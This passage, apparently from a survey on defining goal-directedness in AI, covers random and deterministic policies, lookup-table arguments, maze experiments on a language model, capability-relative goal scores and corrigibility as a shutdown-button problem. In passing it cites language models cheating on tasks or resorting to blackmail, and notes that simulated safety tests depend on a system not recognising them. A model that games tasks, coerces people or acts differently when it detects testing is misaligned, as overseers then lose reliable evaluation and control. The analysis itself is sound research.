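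An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues gives a less artificial example. They took policies for a grid with a cliff and replaced a fraction of the optimal moves with random ones. With 10% replaced, the score was 2.4 for the real reward and 26.1 for the best utility function they could find in a wide class. With 80% replaced, the scores were 0.001 and 0.10. Someone who saw only the score of 0.001 could easily conclude that the policy was random, although it still chose the best move more often than it would by chance.

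### Random movement as a measure of difficulty

Adam Shimi, who wrote the 2021 literature review on goal-directedness with Joe Collman and Michele Campolo, used the random policy to measure goals instead of systems. In his proposal, a goal is a set of states to reach in each environment. For each goal, he asks how reliably and quickly the system reaches it, and how well the goal explains the system's behaviour.

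Shimi's measure of reliability is a system's score for reaching the goal, minus a correction for goals that are easy to reach by accident. The correction is based on how long a uniformly random policy runs before the probability that it has reached the goal passes some threshold. Shimi didn't use the probability that the random policy ever reaches the goal, because in many small worlds this is 1.

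A mouse in a corridor shows why he needed to measure time. It starts at the left-hand wall and moves left or right at random, staying put when it hits the wall. It will eventually reach cheese anywhere in the corridor. The chance that it has reached the cheese passes one half after two moves if the cheese is one cell away, and after fifteen moves if it is four cells away. A system that goes straight to the cheese therefore gives little evidence of a goal when the cheese is one cell away, and more when it is four cells away.

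Shimi's proposal does not automatically give the random mouse a zero. In his version for random policies, reliability depends on the probability of eventually reaching the goal, which is 1 here. The correction should be small for distant cheese, so the random mouse would look quite reliable. But its efficiency is only 4/20, or 0.2, because it needs 20 moves on average to travel four cells.

Shimi didn't know how to choose the threshold. For the third measure, he wanted to compare the system with a trained policy that beat random behaviour by some factor, and he didn't know how to choose that factor either. A commenter objected that the formulas were arbitrary stand-ins for the concepts, and that if several formulas look equally reasonable, at least one of them must be wrong. Shimi agreed after a private conversation. Judging a goal by how easily random behaviour achieves it seems sound, but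 the objection applies to any particular formula for doing so.

### When tossing a coin is the best policy

In the game of matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. Even wins a penny if the coins match, and Odd wins a penny if they don't. If Even plays heads with probability *p* and Odd plays heads with probability *q*, Even's average gain is

(2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1).

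If Even plays heads 70% of the time, Odd can play tails every time and win an average of 0.4 pennies per round. If Even plays heads half the time, Odd's average gain is 0 whatever Odd does. Uniform play is therefore the only policy that Odd can't exploit, and both players use it in the game's only equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing policy alone. Playing uniformly also takes some skill. In experiments, people switch between heads and tails too often, which lets expert opponents predict them.

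A definition may miss this if it treats Odd as a fixed part of the environment. If Odd tosses a fair coin, Even's average gain is 0 for every *p*, so always playing heads is as good as randomising. The goal of winning then behaves like an indifferent utility function, and every policy has a MEG score of 0 towards it. Even has a reason to randomise only if the model includes an opponent who might notice a pattern.

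Changing the stakes can distinguish a player who wants to win from a motor that produces random moves. Suppose Odd has to pay Even three pennies when both coins show heads, and the other payments stay the same. Even can now guarantee an average gain of ⅓ by playing heads a third of the time. A player who wants to win and understands the game should switch to this strategy, but the random motor will keep playing heads half the time.

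Randomising can also help when there is no opponent. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver who has to take the second exit off a motorway to get home. Getting home is worth 4, taking the first exit is worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel worth 1. The driver is absent-minded and can't tell the first exit from the second.

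If the driver continues with probability *p* at each exit, the chance of getting home is *p*(1 − *p*) and the chance of reaching the motel is *p*². The expected payoff is therefore 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*².

| Policy | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Always exit | 0 |
| Always continue | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin at each exit | 1.25 |
| Exit with probability ⅓ at each exit | 1.33 |

A fair coin beats both deterministic policies, though a biased one is better still. If the motel were worth 0, the fair coin would be the unique best policy, with a payoff of 1 against 0 for either deterministic policy. Piccione and Rubinstein credit Isbell with showing that a driver who is not absent-minded, and so never confuses an earlier decision with a later one, always has a fixed plan that does at least as well as randomising. McGregor and colleagues recognise absent-mindedness as an exception to their theorem that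 only deterministic policies can be uniquely optimal.

MEG's bounds would conflict in the version with the worthless motel, where the uniformly random policy is also the unique best policy. It should score 0 because it is uniformly random, but it should also get the maximum, which is 2 ln 2, or 1.39, for two decisions, because it is the unique best policy. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this contradiction because their proof relies on some deterministic policy always being optimal. Their models allow a different rule for each decision, which the driver can't follow. Anyone who extends MEG to forgetful systems will have to give up one of the two results. If they keep random guessing as the baseline, the best possible driver will score 0.

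It is also unclear when to judge whether the driver's policy is optimal. For a driver planning in the bar before setting off, the best policy is to continue at each exit with probability ⅔. A driver who follows this policy and reaches an exit should assign probability 0.6 to its being the first. Piccione and Rubinstein show that recalculating the best policy with this belief gives a probability of continuing of ⅓. A definition based on optimality would need to specify which calculation to use.

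Such cases may matter for AI systems. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, point out that safety tests in simulated environments work properly only if the system can't tell that it is in a simulation, which also requires it to forget whether it has acted in one before. In one of their examples, the payoff is 10 for leaving at the third of three exits, 1 for driving past all three, and 0 otherwise. Always continuing gives a payoff of 1, and tossing a fair coin at each exit gives 1.375 on average. The best policy is to continue with probability 20/27, which gives about 1.83 on average.

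### Tossing once or every time

The absent-minded driver could instead toss one coin in the bar and do the same thing at both exits. This gives "always exit" or "always continue" with equal probability, for an average payoff of 0.5. Tossing a new coin at each exit averages 1.25. Randomising only once can never beat the best fixed plan, because its expected payoff is an average of the payoffs of fixed plans.

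A player with a good memory gets the same payoff whether they make their random draws before the game or during it. *How do we remember the past in randomised strategies?* (2010) explains that if players can identify each action by its position in the game, they can make all their draws before the start and look up each one when they need it. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) notes that this equivalence fails when players forget, since using stored draws requires memory. For example, a player who doesn't know which exit they have reached can't follow the instruction "continue at the first exit, leave at the second."

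The mouse with two possible observations could toss a new coin for every move, or it could follow a two-line table that someone filled in by tossing coins. Definitions of goal-directedness can treat these two procedures differently even when memory is perfect.

| Test | New coin every time | Table filled in once |
|---|---|---|
| MEG towards the cheese | 0 | 0 or 0.69, with an average of 0.35 |
| MEG towards its own moves, given what it sees | 0 | 0.69 |
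| Unique best policy for some utility function | no | yes |

The average is 0.35 because two of the four possible tables make the mouse seek or avoid the cheese perfectly. But if the tester scores the whole procedure before anyone tosses the coins, the mouse is equally likely to go either way whatever it sees, and the score is 0. The tester should score the finished table if the mouse keeps it between runs, and the whole procedure if someone fills in a new table for each run.

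With a larger table, accidental success at finding cheese matters much less. In the student's 1,000 rooms, a table of 2,000 coin tosses scores about 0.25 on average towards the number of cheeses eaten, out of a maximum of 693. It scores the full 693 towards its own moves, given what the mouse sees, because anyone with a copy of the table can predict every move.

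## Lookup tables: does identical behaviour earn an identical verdict?

Nobody would mistake the moves of a randomly filled lookup table for a plan. A table full of good moves is harder to judge, because behavioural and structural definitions can give different verdicts on it. Philosophers disagreed in the same way about intelligence decades before AI safety researchers disagreed about goals.

### Block's conversation machine

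The philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, set out to refute a definition based on the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. According to this definition, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Block describes a machine that has the capacity but, in his view, no intelligence:

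1. Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour. The list is finite, because English has finitely many words and people type at a limited speed.
2. They keep only the conversations in which the second speaker always replies sensibly.
3. The judge types a sentence. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the second sentence.
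4. The judge replies. The machine finds the conversations that begin with these three sentences, picks one, types the fourth, and so on.

The programmers might store whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would have said. The machine would then chat like Aunt Bertha for an hour, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because any clever pun it made would be one a programmer had thought of.

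Block uses an example to answer the charge that he is giving "intelligence" a new meaning. Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once and looks like a genius until we learn that he copies each grandmaster's moves against the other. Our opinion of Jones changes although his moves don't, so our ordinary concept of intelligence already depends partly on how someone produces their behaviour.

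Block's view, which he calls psychologism, is a fairly weak structural view because it excludes one kind of mechanism without requiring any other. Under it, Martians who thought by quite different methods from ours could still be intelligent. A tester can likewise reject a lookup table without specifying how a real planner works inside.

The argument can be adapted to goals. Suppose Aunt Bertha wants visitors and, whatever the judge says, gradually steers the conversation towards an invitation to tea. The machine would do this just as skilfully. A behavioural definition that attributes this goal to Aunt Bertha for the hour must also attribute it to the machine, whereas Block would presumably say that only Aunt Bertha wanted visitors.

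### The size of the table

Block considers the objection that his machine is impossibly large. By one estimate, there are 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word English sentences. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that a definition of a concept has to be correct in imaginary cases too, so the machine only needs to be logically possible.

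Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation a lookup-table machine could physically support. He assumed speech runs at 200 words a minute and carries 5 bits a word, or about 16.7 bits a second. Each extra bit of conversation doubles the number of possible conversations, so the longest test, in seconds, is the base-2 logarithm of the memory in bits, divided by 16.7.

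| Memory | Longest conversation |
|---|---|
| The whole universe, with one bit in each of the smallest volumes physics recognises | 36.6 seconds |
| The same density, but only as far away as light can travel in time | about 27 seconds |
| A ball one mile in radius, with a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

If the universe were ten times older, and so ten times wider, the first figure would rise by only 0.6 seconds. Shieber says in a 2015 blog post, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, that a test this short is not a Turing Test. His result supports using the test as evidence about real machines, but it doesn't answer Block's objection to the definition, which also covers machines that nobody could build.

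A behaviourist could therefore amend the definition to require sensible replies without an exponential growth in resources. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives a reason for doing so. To explain how a compact program could hold a conversation, we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason, but we need not suppose this of a giant table. Aaronson is reluctant to endorse the odd consequence that an efficient program would have a mind because it was efficient, while a table with exactly the same behaviour would not.

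Block had already considered this amendment and regarded it as a concession, because a limit on resources is a condition on what happens inside the system. He also doubted that it would exclude every mindless imitation. A computer that worked out the motion of every particle in your body could reply exactly as you would, without needing exponentially more resources as the conversation went on. Block thinks this computer wouldn't be intelligent either, but many people would find that much less obvious than his verdict on the lookup table.

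### Could the table itself be a mind?

Computer scientist Drew McDermott's *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013) challenges the toaster verdict. If cognitive scientists one day wrote a program that models a human mind, another program could automatically transform it into a table by working out its reply to every possible conversation in advance. Programmers often speed up software by storing answers ahead of time, and they don't usually think this changes what the software does.

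Nobody has to invent the replies in this version, so we can't credit them to clever programmers. Drew McDermott argues that anyone who grants mental states to the original program should also grant them to the optimised one, which has "the same intelligence, just a shorter lifespan". He thinks Block's readers look for intelligence in the simple lookup procedure when they should consider the table as a whole.

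Drew McDermott's argument depends on how much an optimisation can remove before the result stops being the same program. Someone who thinks wanting something is a process will say the process happened while the table was being made, and the table only records it. McDermott claims only that we can't dismiss the table's intelligence out of hand, which seems right.

Block also shows how much "identical behaviour" demands. Aunt Bertha would probably take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so the table has to store a time for every character. The judges also must not compare notes, because they might notice that the same table had answered all of them. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's defect lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If that is correct, a behaviourist can reject the machine without examining those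 processes.

### Two tic-tac-toe players

Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* describes two tic-tac-toe players that choose the same moves. One uses the minimax algorithm, which works through every possible continuation and picks the move with the best result against an opponent who always replies as well as possible. The other looks up its moves in a table. Tic-tac-toe has only 4,520 reachable positions in which the game is not yet over, so the full table would fit on a floppy disk.

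The two players make the same moves in every ordinary game. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the table still completes its own rows, while the searching player chooses another square whenever that gives a better result.

Whether the players have the same policy depends on what counts as an observation. If an observation is just the board, their policies are identical and every behavioural definition must give them the same verdict. If it also includes the rules, their policies differ, and a behavioural definition can distinguish them without referring to their internal workings.

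A larger table, with 9,040 entries, can cover both versions of the game. If any combination of the eight lines on the board might count as winning, there are 2⁸ = 256 sets of rules, and the table needs more than a million entries. The searching player needs only a list of the winning lines. Rule changes can therefore distinguish any particular table from the searching player, but a bigger table can handle any fixed collection of changes.

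### The case for judging behaviour alone

Two systems that respond identically to every possible input will do the same good and harm. People who want a definition of goal-directedness to predict which systems are dangerous therefore have little reason to judge the two differently. *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* argues that we really care about a range of behaviours, such as pursuing subgoals that are useful for almost any goal. It adds that even a purely structural definition would constrain how a system behaves, so someone still has to work out which behaviours belong in the range.

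*Three levels of motivation* imagines Tiffany, a tic-tac-toe program whose maker played every possible game and hard-coded the responses. The essay argues that if the program plays well enough, we should still describe it as optimising for tic-tac-toe performance, because that description lets us predict its moves. Knowing that it looks up the answers doesn't let us predict them unless we have a copy of the table.

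One objection is that the principle that identical behaviour deserves an identical verdict may be correct but of little use, because the cases it covers hardly ever occur. Nobody observes a system's behaviour on all possible inputs. Two players that have matched in a thousand games may still differ in the next, and knowing how they work is then the best guide to what they will do. For a system as capable as a person, only an absurdly large table could match the behaviour without doing much the same thinking.

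### Where the table came from

Eliezer Yudkowsky responds to giant lookup tables by asking where they came from. He was writing about consciousness, but the reasoning also applies to goals. The student's 1,000 rooms allowed 2,000 possible observations, so filling in the table by coin tosses would produce the cheese-seeking moves with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10⁶⁰². Anyone who finds such a table can be practically certain that it came from some process sensitive to where the cheese was. Similarly, the answers in a table that talks like a person almost certainly came from a person or from something that modelled one.

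Block would agree that the answers came from a mind. He infers that the machine has no mind of its own, whereas Yudkowsky argues that the table isn't an example of intelligent behaviour appearing without intelligence. Both can be right, because Block's claim is about the table itself and Yudkowsky's is about how the table came to exist.

In 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* describes such architecture as internal structure that makes a system agentic, usually involving some kind of search. Garrabrant didn't consider a giant lookup table a direct counterexample, because finding a good one might require an agent-like search. A short program that prints every possible table isn't a counterexample either, since somebody still has to pick out the good one. He conjectured that there must be agent-like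 architecture in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to our attention.

One commenter asked about the Sphex wasp, which responds to the same stimulus with the same routine every time. Garrabrant wanted his idea of agent-like architecture to be general enough to include evolution, which produced the wasp. But he suspected that evolution can't produce much more than wasp-like behaviour without also producing something that does its own searching. He also noted that the conjecture becomes trivially true if we define agent-like behaviour as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce.

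A definition that takes history into account could give different verdicts on two otherwise identical copies of the cheese-seeking table if one came from a planner and the other from a very lucky series of coin tosses. Such a definition is neither behavioural nor structural in the usual sense. It may be acceptable for studying where agents come from, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to switch one of the tables on.

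### How small can a table be?

Alfred Harwood's *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* shows that one extra fact, the length of the program, can sometimes settle whether a system is a table. Harwood defines a lookup table as a program that stores a representation of every input and output and searches through them for the right entry. Suppose someone tests a program on 100 inputs, each a billion bits long, and gets 100 outputs of the same length. A table that stored all of this in full would take at least 200 billion bits, but a clever programmer could replace each string with a short codeword. The lower bound comes from asking how short the codewords can be:

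1. Let *N* be the number of entries, counting inputs and outputs separately. If the *i*-th distinct string appears *nᵢ* times and has a codeword of *lᵢ* bits, the table's total length is Σ *nᵢlᵢ*.
2. The program has to be able to tell where one codeword ends and the next begins. This is possible only if Σ 2^(−*lᵢ*) ≤ 1, a result called the Kraft–McMillan inequality. A one-bit codeword uses up half of this allowance, a two-bit codeword uses up a quarter, and so on.
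3. Minimising the total length under this condition gives *lᵢ* = log₂(*N*/*nᵢ*), so common strings get shorter codewords.
4. The table therefore needs at least Σ *nᵢ* log₂(*N*/*nᵢ*) bits.

If every entry is different, each *nᵢ* is 1 and the bound is *N* log₂ *N*. With 100 distinct pairs, *N* is 200 and the bound is 200 × 7.644, or about 1,529 bits. Real codewords have whole numbers of bits, which raises the minimum to 1,544. The program also needs instructions for searching the table and decoding the codewords. A 1,500-bit program that answers all 100 inputs correctly therefore can't be a lookup table in Harwood's sense. For a 1,000-bit program, 71 distinct pairs are enough to rule out a lookup table.

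Repeated outputs make the table smaller. Suppose a mouse has 100 possible observations and goes left for half of them and right for the rest. The inputs still need 100 × log₂ 200 = 764 bits, but the outputs need only 100 × log₂ 4 = 200, totalling 964. For a mouse that always goes left, the total is 864 bits, even though a program that prints "left" would be tiny. Harwood therefore recommends testing inputs that should give many different outputs.

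Ruling out a table doesn't show that the program computes the function the tester had in mind, since the program may compute another function that agrees on those inputs. The bound also depends on the table storing every input. Programmers often number the inputs and store only the outputs, in order. For the mouse with 100 observations, this would take 100 bits plus a short program, far less than 964 bits. Most programmers would still call this a lookup table, so a program too short to be Harwood's kind of table may still be a table in the everyday sense.

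### Hybrids and compressed tables

Some of the post's readers doubted that the line between computing and looking up was clear enough to prove anything about. One suggested a program that divides its input by some number and looks up the remainder in a table. Harwood agreed that such hybrids exist but thought one could still tell which part was the table.

In Harwood's example, the function squares the last digit of a whole number. A program could compute the last digit and then look up its square in a ten-line table. This program works for every whole number, and each line of the table covers many inputs. Harwood counts it as really computing the function, because finding the last digit captures something important about how the function works. A full lookup table, by contrast, has an identifiable row for each input, even after compression.

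Another reader pointed out that a table might use such a rule to answer every input, including ones its maker never considered. The number of different outputs would then be a safer guide to the table's minimum size than the number of inputs tested. Harwood agreed that this is the right limit for ruling out a table anywhere in the program.

A third objection was that calculating a function is just a very good way of compressing its lookup table, so the distinction shouldn't matter for most practical purposes. Harwood replied with the example of two AIs that do equally well in training. One has learned to compute the best strategy, and the other has learned a table of it. Knowing which is which helps predict what they will do on inputs outside their training.

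He conceded that if a table covered every possible input, there would be little distinction left. On this point he sides with the behaviourists against Block. He cares about structure because real programs are much smaller than the set of inputs they might face, so a table will eventually lack an entry for some input. The reader answered that knowing which algorithm a program uses is almost always more important than knowing whether it is a table, and that nearly all real programs mix the two. They ended without any substantive disagreement.

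### Using length to filter out tables

Alex Altair uses the same idea in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), which tries to turn Garrabrant's question into mathematics. Altair uses description length to rule out mechanisms that nobody would call agents, whereas Campolo treated a short description as a mark of a goal. Altair's working hypothesis is that an agent has a model of the world, a planning module that predicts the results of possible actions, and a representation of its values for choosing between those results.

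The procedure starts with a large class of policies and a varied class of environments. It runs every policy in every environment and discards the policies that perform badly. For any policy that survives, there is a lookup table that performs equally well, so performance alone can't show that the survivors are agents. Altair therefore sets a maximum description length. A table needs a row for every sequence of observations, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with time, so tables soon exceed the limit.

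The limit can't be too strict. If it allowed only ten-line programs, perhaps none would perform well, so Altair sets it no lower than the length of an actual agent's description. The environments also have to be varied enough. In mazes without loops, for example, a short policy that follows the left-hand wall always finds the exit, even though it has no model of the maze and no plan.

Altair hopes for a theorem that gives a minimum amount of agent structure for any policy, based on its length, how long it has run, and how far its performance falls short of the ideal. He notes that a theorem whose minimum was always zero would be true, so the result is interesting only if the minimum rises as the conditions become more demanding. He had neither a precise conjecture nor a proof, and said that a disproof would be equally exciting. He also suggests adding environments instead of limiting length.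 This amounts to repeating Shah's change of rules as often as necessary, since a finite table will eventually meet an environment it has no rows for.

### A language model in altered mazes

Language models are too complicated to check line by line for a lookup table, but researchers can change a task and see how a model's performance changes. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the model GPT-OSS-20B text maps of grids and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids (7 × 7) to 78.7% on the largest (15 × 15), and from 100% on completely open grids to 66.6% in the densest mazes, which had no circular paths.

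Arghal and colleagues then changed the grids in four ways that keep the difficulty the same: reflecting them, rotating them by 90 degrees, swapping the start and the goal, and exchanging rows with columns. None of the changes had a statistically significant effect on the model's performance. They conclude that its behaviour depends on the task, not on incidental features of particular grids.

How much the matching scores on rotated grids show depends on how the original grids were generated. If the generator favoured no direction, a rotated grid is just another random grid, so the average scores should match even for a model that is much better at moving right than left. The match is evidence that the model has not memorised particular layouts, but few people would expect it to do so with random grids.

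Their experiments with keys are more revealing. In one set of grids, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, so the model had to fetch a key first. A second set had no door, which made the key useless. A third had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, and a matching grid without the key served as a control.

| Grid | Reached the goal | Optimal moves | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|---|
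| Key and locked door | 100% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Key but no door | 98.9% | 97.2% | 17% |
| Two routes, one with a key | 71.4% | 76.0% | 67.3% |
| Two routes, no key | 75.5% | 74.3% | – |

Removing the door resembles Shah's change of rules, because an action that used to help no longer does. A perfect planner would ignore the useless key unless it lay on the way. The model usually ignored it too, but 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes interferes with the goal in its instructions. The model seems to plan well but also to have some habits that resemble table entries.

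Arghal and colleagues also trained classifiers to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activations, and the better kind identified about 70% of the squares correctly. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. They take this as a sign that many errors come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a missing goal. But two of the four possible moves are often optimal on an open grid, so some of these moves may be right on the reconstructed grid by chance.

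Whether the model uses this internal map is less certain. Altering the activations in one layer at a time, at the positions where the classifiers had read the map, didn't change the model's moves. Its moves changed only when all the layers were altered at once.

### Language models as tables of small circuits

In March 2026 a LessWrong post, *LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, argued that language models might be very capable without being agents inside. Its author says that in 2019 they would have expected systems this capable to pursue their goals ruthlessly and be almost uncontrollable, but that current models don't behave like that. The post suggests this is because a model contains a huge number of circuits, small computations that each take only a few steps. The network stores them on top of one another, so it can hold more circuits than it has neurons, and selects and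 combines them as needed.

These circuits can process inputs that nobody has seen before and pass their results to other circuits, whereas the entries in Block's machine are finished replies. The whole model would be a hybrid by Harwood's standards. It would also be much shorter than a full table of its own behaviour, so Altair's limit on length wouldn't exclude it.

The author points out that when a model cheats on a task or resorts to blackmail, the action tends to look like one more strategy to try, not part of a larger hidden plan. If the theory is right, developers could make a model safe by finding and suppressing its bad circuits one at a time. The author guesses, very speculatively, that a trillion-parameter model contains fewer than a quadrillion circuits, and that thorough enough training could check nearly all of them.

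Several readers accepted the description but not the conclusions. According to the post, long searches are difficult for a model because it produces only a single word or word fragment at each step, and this bottleneck holds about ten bits. One reader answered that people also have limited short-term memories and mostly use shallow heuristics. Others pointed out that a model can also consult its own earlier internal states, which hold far more than ten bits.

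Another reader observed that simple circuits can be combined into any program, as logic gates are in a computer. In a further reply, a commenter expected the circuits to be even shorter and easier to combine than the author supposed, and concluded that the resulting structure could be "very agentic, when large enough". This seems the most serious problem for the theory. Minimax consists of simple steps such as comparing two numbers, so finding only simple parts in a tic-tac-toe program wouldn't show that it doesn't search. The author concedes that long chains of written reasoning might link enough circuits to make the argument moot.

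*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026), an unfinished draft from the following month, makes the more testable claim that language models can do exactly those tasks that are close enough to ones they have trained on. In the draft's example, the rules of chess are altered. A good human player should do only somewhat worse than at ordinary chess, while a language model should do far worse because so much of its skill comes from imitation.

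The draft also allows for a model to succeed at a rare task if it can break the task down into common ones. For example, few people have ever asked for the product of 132 and 832 together with the capital of Bolivia, but each half is routine. This exception could make the theory vacuous, because even a proof of an unsolved conjecture, which can't be in the training data, consists of small steps, many of them familiar. Testing the theory would require deciding, before seeing the result, which tasks count as common and which combinations the model can handle.

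## Systems that cannot act, and safety definitions that doing nothing satisfies

A stone has only one option, so it never chooses a worse one, and it never resists anybody. It therefore meets every condition that only forbids bad choices. This is usually a problem for a definition of goal-directedness, which should not count a stone as perfectly pursuing any goal. It is less clearly a problem for a definition of safety, because stones are fairly safe.

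### The stone's MEG score

A decision among *n* options can add at most ln *n* to a system's MEG score. A stone whose only action is "stay" has *n* = 1, so its highest possible score is ln 1 = 0, which is also the lowest. Calculating the score directly gives the same result. Any prediction of the stone's behaviour gives "stay" a probability of 1, and so does guessing at random, so the improvement over guessing is ln 1 − ln 1 = 0. The score remains 0 over repeated decisions because each one adds 0.

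The stone has only one policy, so that policy is both uniformly random, which should give it the lowest score, and the best available, which should give it the highest. A tester could read its score of 0 as "minimally goal-directed" or "maximally goal-directed" with equal justification.

Dividing each score by its maximum would make different tasks easier to compare. The cheese-seeking mouse would then get 0.69/0.69 = 1, but the stone would get 0/0, which is undefined. Dividing by the number of decisions avoids this, but steps that offer no choice then lower the average. Suppose a mouse chooses the cheese once and then slides down a tube for nine steps with no further choice. Its total is still 0.69, but its average over ten "decisions" is 0.07, although it did everything it could to get the cheese.

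The modeller can also raise the stone's score by listing an action that the stone never takes. If the options are "stay" and "roll away", and the target is where the stone ends up, a utility function that favours its present position predicts "stay" perfectly. The score rises to ln 1 − ln ½ = 0.69, the maximum. The stone now counts as a constant policy, although the stone itself has not changed. Before calculating a score, a tester should therefore ask for evidence that the system could take each listed action.

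### Goals that the system cannot affect

A proposition by MacDermott and colleagues covers systems that can act, but not on the thing in question. They represent a situation as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. If no chain of arrows leads from a system's decisions to anything that the utility function depends on, the system's MEG for that function is 0. The proof is short:

1. Nothing the system does affects the utility, so every policy has the same expected utility.
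2. The most random policy with that expected utility is the uniformly random one, which is therefore the only candidate for predicting the system.
3. That policy predicts no better than guessing, so the score is 0.

Under the definition "maximises some utility function", a mouse that always goes left counts as a perfect maximiser of tomorrow's sunshine. The proposition instead gives it a score of 0.

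A tester can check the proposition against the three cases from Rajcic and Søgaard in which random behaviour looks optimal: a grid with no cheese, a cheese-craving stone in place of the mouse, and a black hole in place of the cheese.

They object that, without some qualification, every agent counts as goal-directed towards everything it cannot influence. The proposition resolves this, since a mouse in a grid with no cheese scores 0. No behaviour in that grid could score higher, so a tester who wants to know whether the mouse likes cheese has to add cheese and measure again.

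Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the proposition may already deal with the stone. It gives the right number, but adding cheese won't help here because the stone scores 0 out of a possible 0 in every grid.

The mouse ends up in the black hole whichever way it goes, but its move determines its route, so a modeller might reasonably draw an arrow from the move to the outcome. The proposition as stated would then not apply. However, the proof uses the missing arrow only to show that all policies have the same expected utility, which is true here anyway. The mouse therefore scores 0 for the goal of reaching the black hole. The same reasoning applies to a mouse that has to choose a side while a screen hides the cheese.

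The choice of target variables affects the score more than the arrow does. If the target variables also record which side the mouse enters the black hole from, a mouse that always goes left scores 0.69. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the verdict depends on how we formalise the case, but once we fix the utility function, drawing a redundant arrow doesn't change the score.

### Measuring goal pursuit relative to ability

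Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that the score from Everitt and colleagues might handle the stone and the black hole. The score divides a system's improvement over random behaviour by the largest improvement its capabilities allow.

The hard part is finding that largest improvement, since nobody can simply look up what a language model is capable of. Everitt and colleagues break a task into parts and test the model on each part separately. For the task of building the tallest two-block tower, the procedure is as follows:

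1. Ask the model to estimate the height of one block, using as many noisy measurements as it likes, and record its errors.
2. Simulate a builder that makes errors like these and always stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. The average over 10,000 simulations is the best the model should be able to do.
3. Simulate a builder that picks two blocks at random.
4. Compare both with the towers that the model actually builds.

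The noise has a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. A single measurement of a 10 cm block is therefore typically wrong by about 1 cm, but a model can reduce the error to about 0.2 cm by averaging 25 measurements.

In another task, the model has to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, it also has to build the towers, while a fifth of its actions go wrong at random and a fifth of the status updates include an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The last task adds measuring the blocks to all of this.

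Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in the spring of 2025, and most were not fully goal-directed. All eight took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, but continued without doing so. One of its readings was 11.32 cm, although no block was taller than 10 cm.

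Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is some evidence that the score reflects a lasting property of each model. The score also differs from raw performance. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at carrying out a plan when that was all it had to do, but it did no better than the other models when it also had to make the plan, so its score was lower. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to bring it up to its full ability.

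A model with a low score may still have goals. Everitt and colleagues measure only the pursuit of the goal in the prompt, and they point out that developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short. Such a model might skip measurements because it is pursuing brevity.

The formula gives 0/0 for the stone and the black hole, as it did for the mouse whose cheese was behind a screen. The stone is therefore not penalized for what it can't do, but only because its score is undefined. An undefined score seems right if the question is whether the stone uses its abilities.

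Systems that can barely affect the outcome cause more trouble in practice than a stone, which can't affect it at all. Suppose random behaviour succeeds 50% of the time and the system can reach at most 51%. Over 100 trials, chance alone typically moves the observed success rate by about 5 percentage points. Dividing that by the 1-point range between random and best performance gives an error of about 5 on a scale that is supposed to stop at 1.

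Everitt and colleagues left out runs that a model failed to finish in a reasonable number of steps, usually around 100, so a stone would not have appeared in the results of this experiment. They had to exclude runs only occasionally, mostly with small models. But the rule would also remove a model that could do the task and made no attempt, which would be a clear case of low goal-directedness.

### Corrigibility as a list of prohibitions

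The stone is more likely to satisfy a definition of corrigibility than to get a meaningless number from it. Most later work starts from the four-part definition in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), and the stone fails only one of the four parts outright.

| A corrigible system should | The stone |
|---|---|
| tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off | tolerates them but can't assist |
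| not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers | passes |
| tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them | fails |
| preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it creates new subsystems | passes, since it creates none |

The duty to repair or report is the only part that always requires the system to do something. A different trivial system may satisfy even this part. A machine that prints "the button is broken" every minute will report every breakage, but it will also make many false reports. To exclude it, a tester has to require that the reports be informative.

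Soares and colleagues then study a simpler problem, in which programmers can press a shutdown button. They look for a utility function that meets five conditions:

1. It gives the system a reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It gives the system no reason to prevent this.
3. It gives the system no reason to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
4. It gives the system a reason to build other systems only if they also obey shutdown commands.
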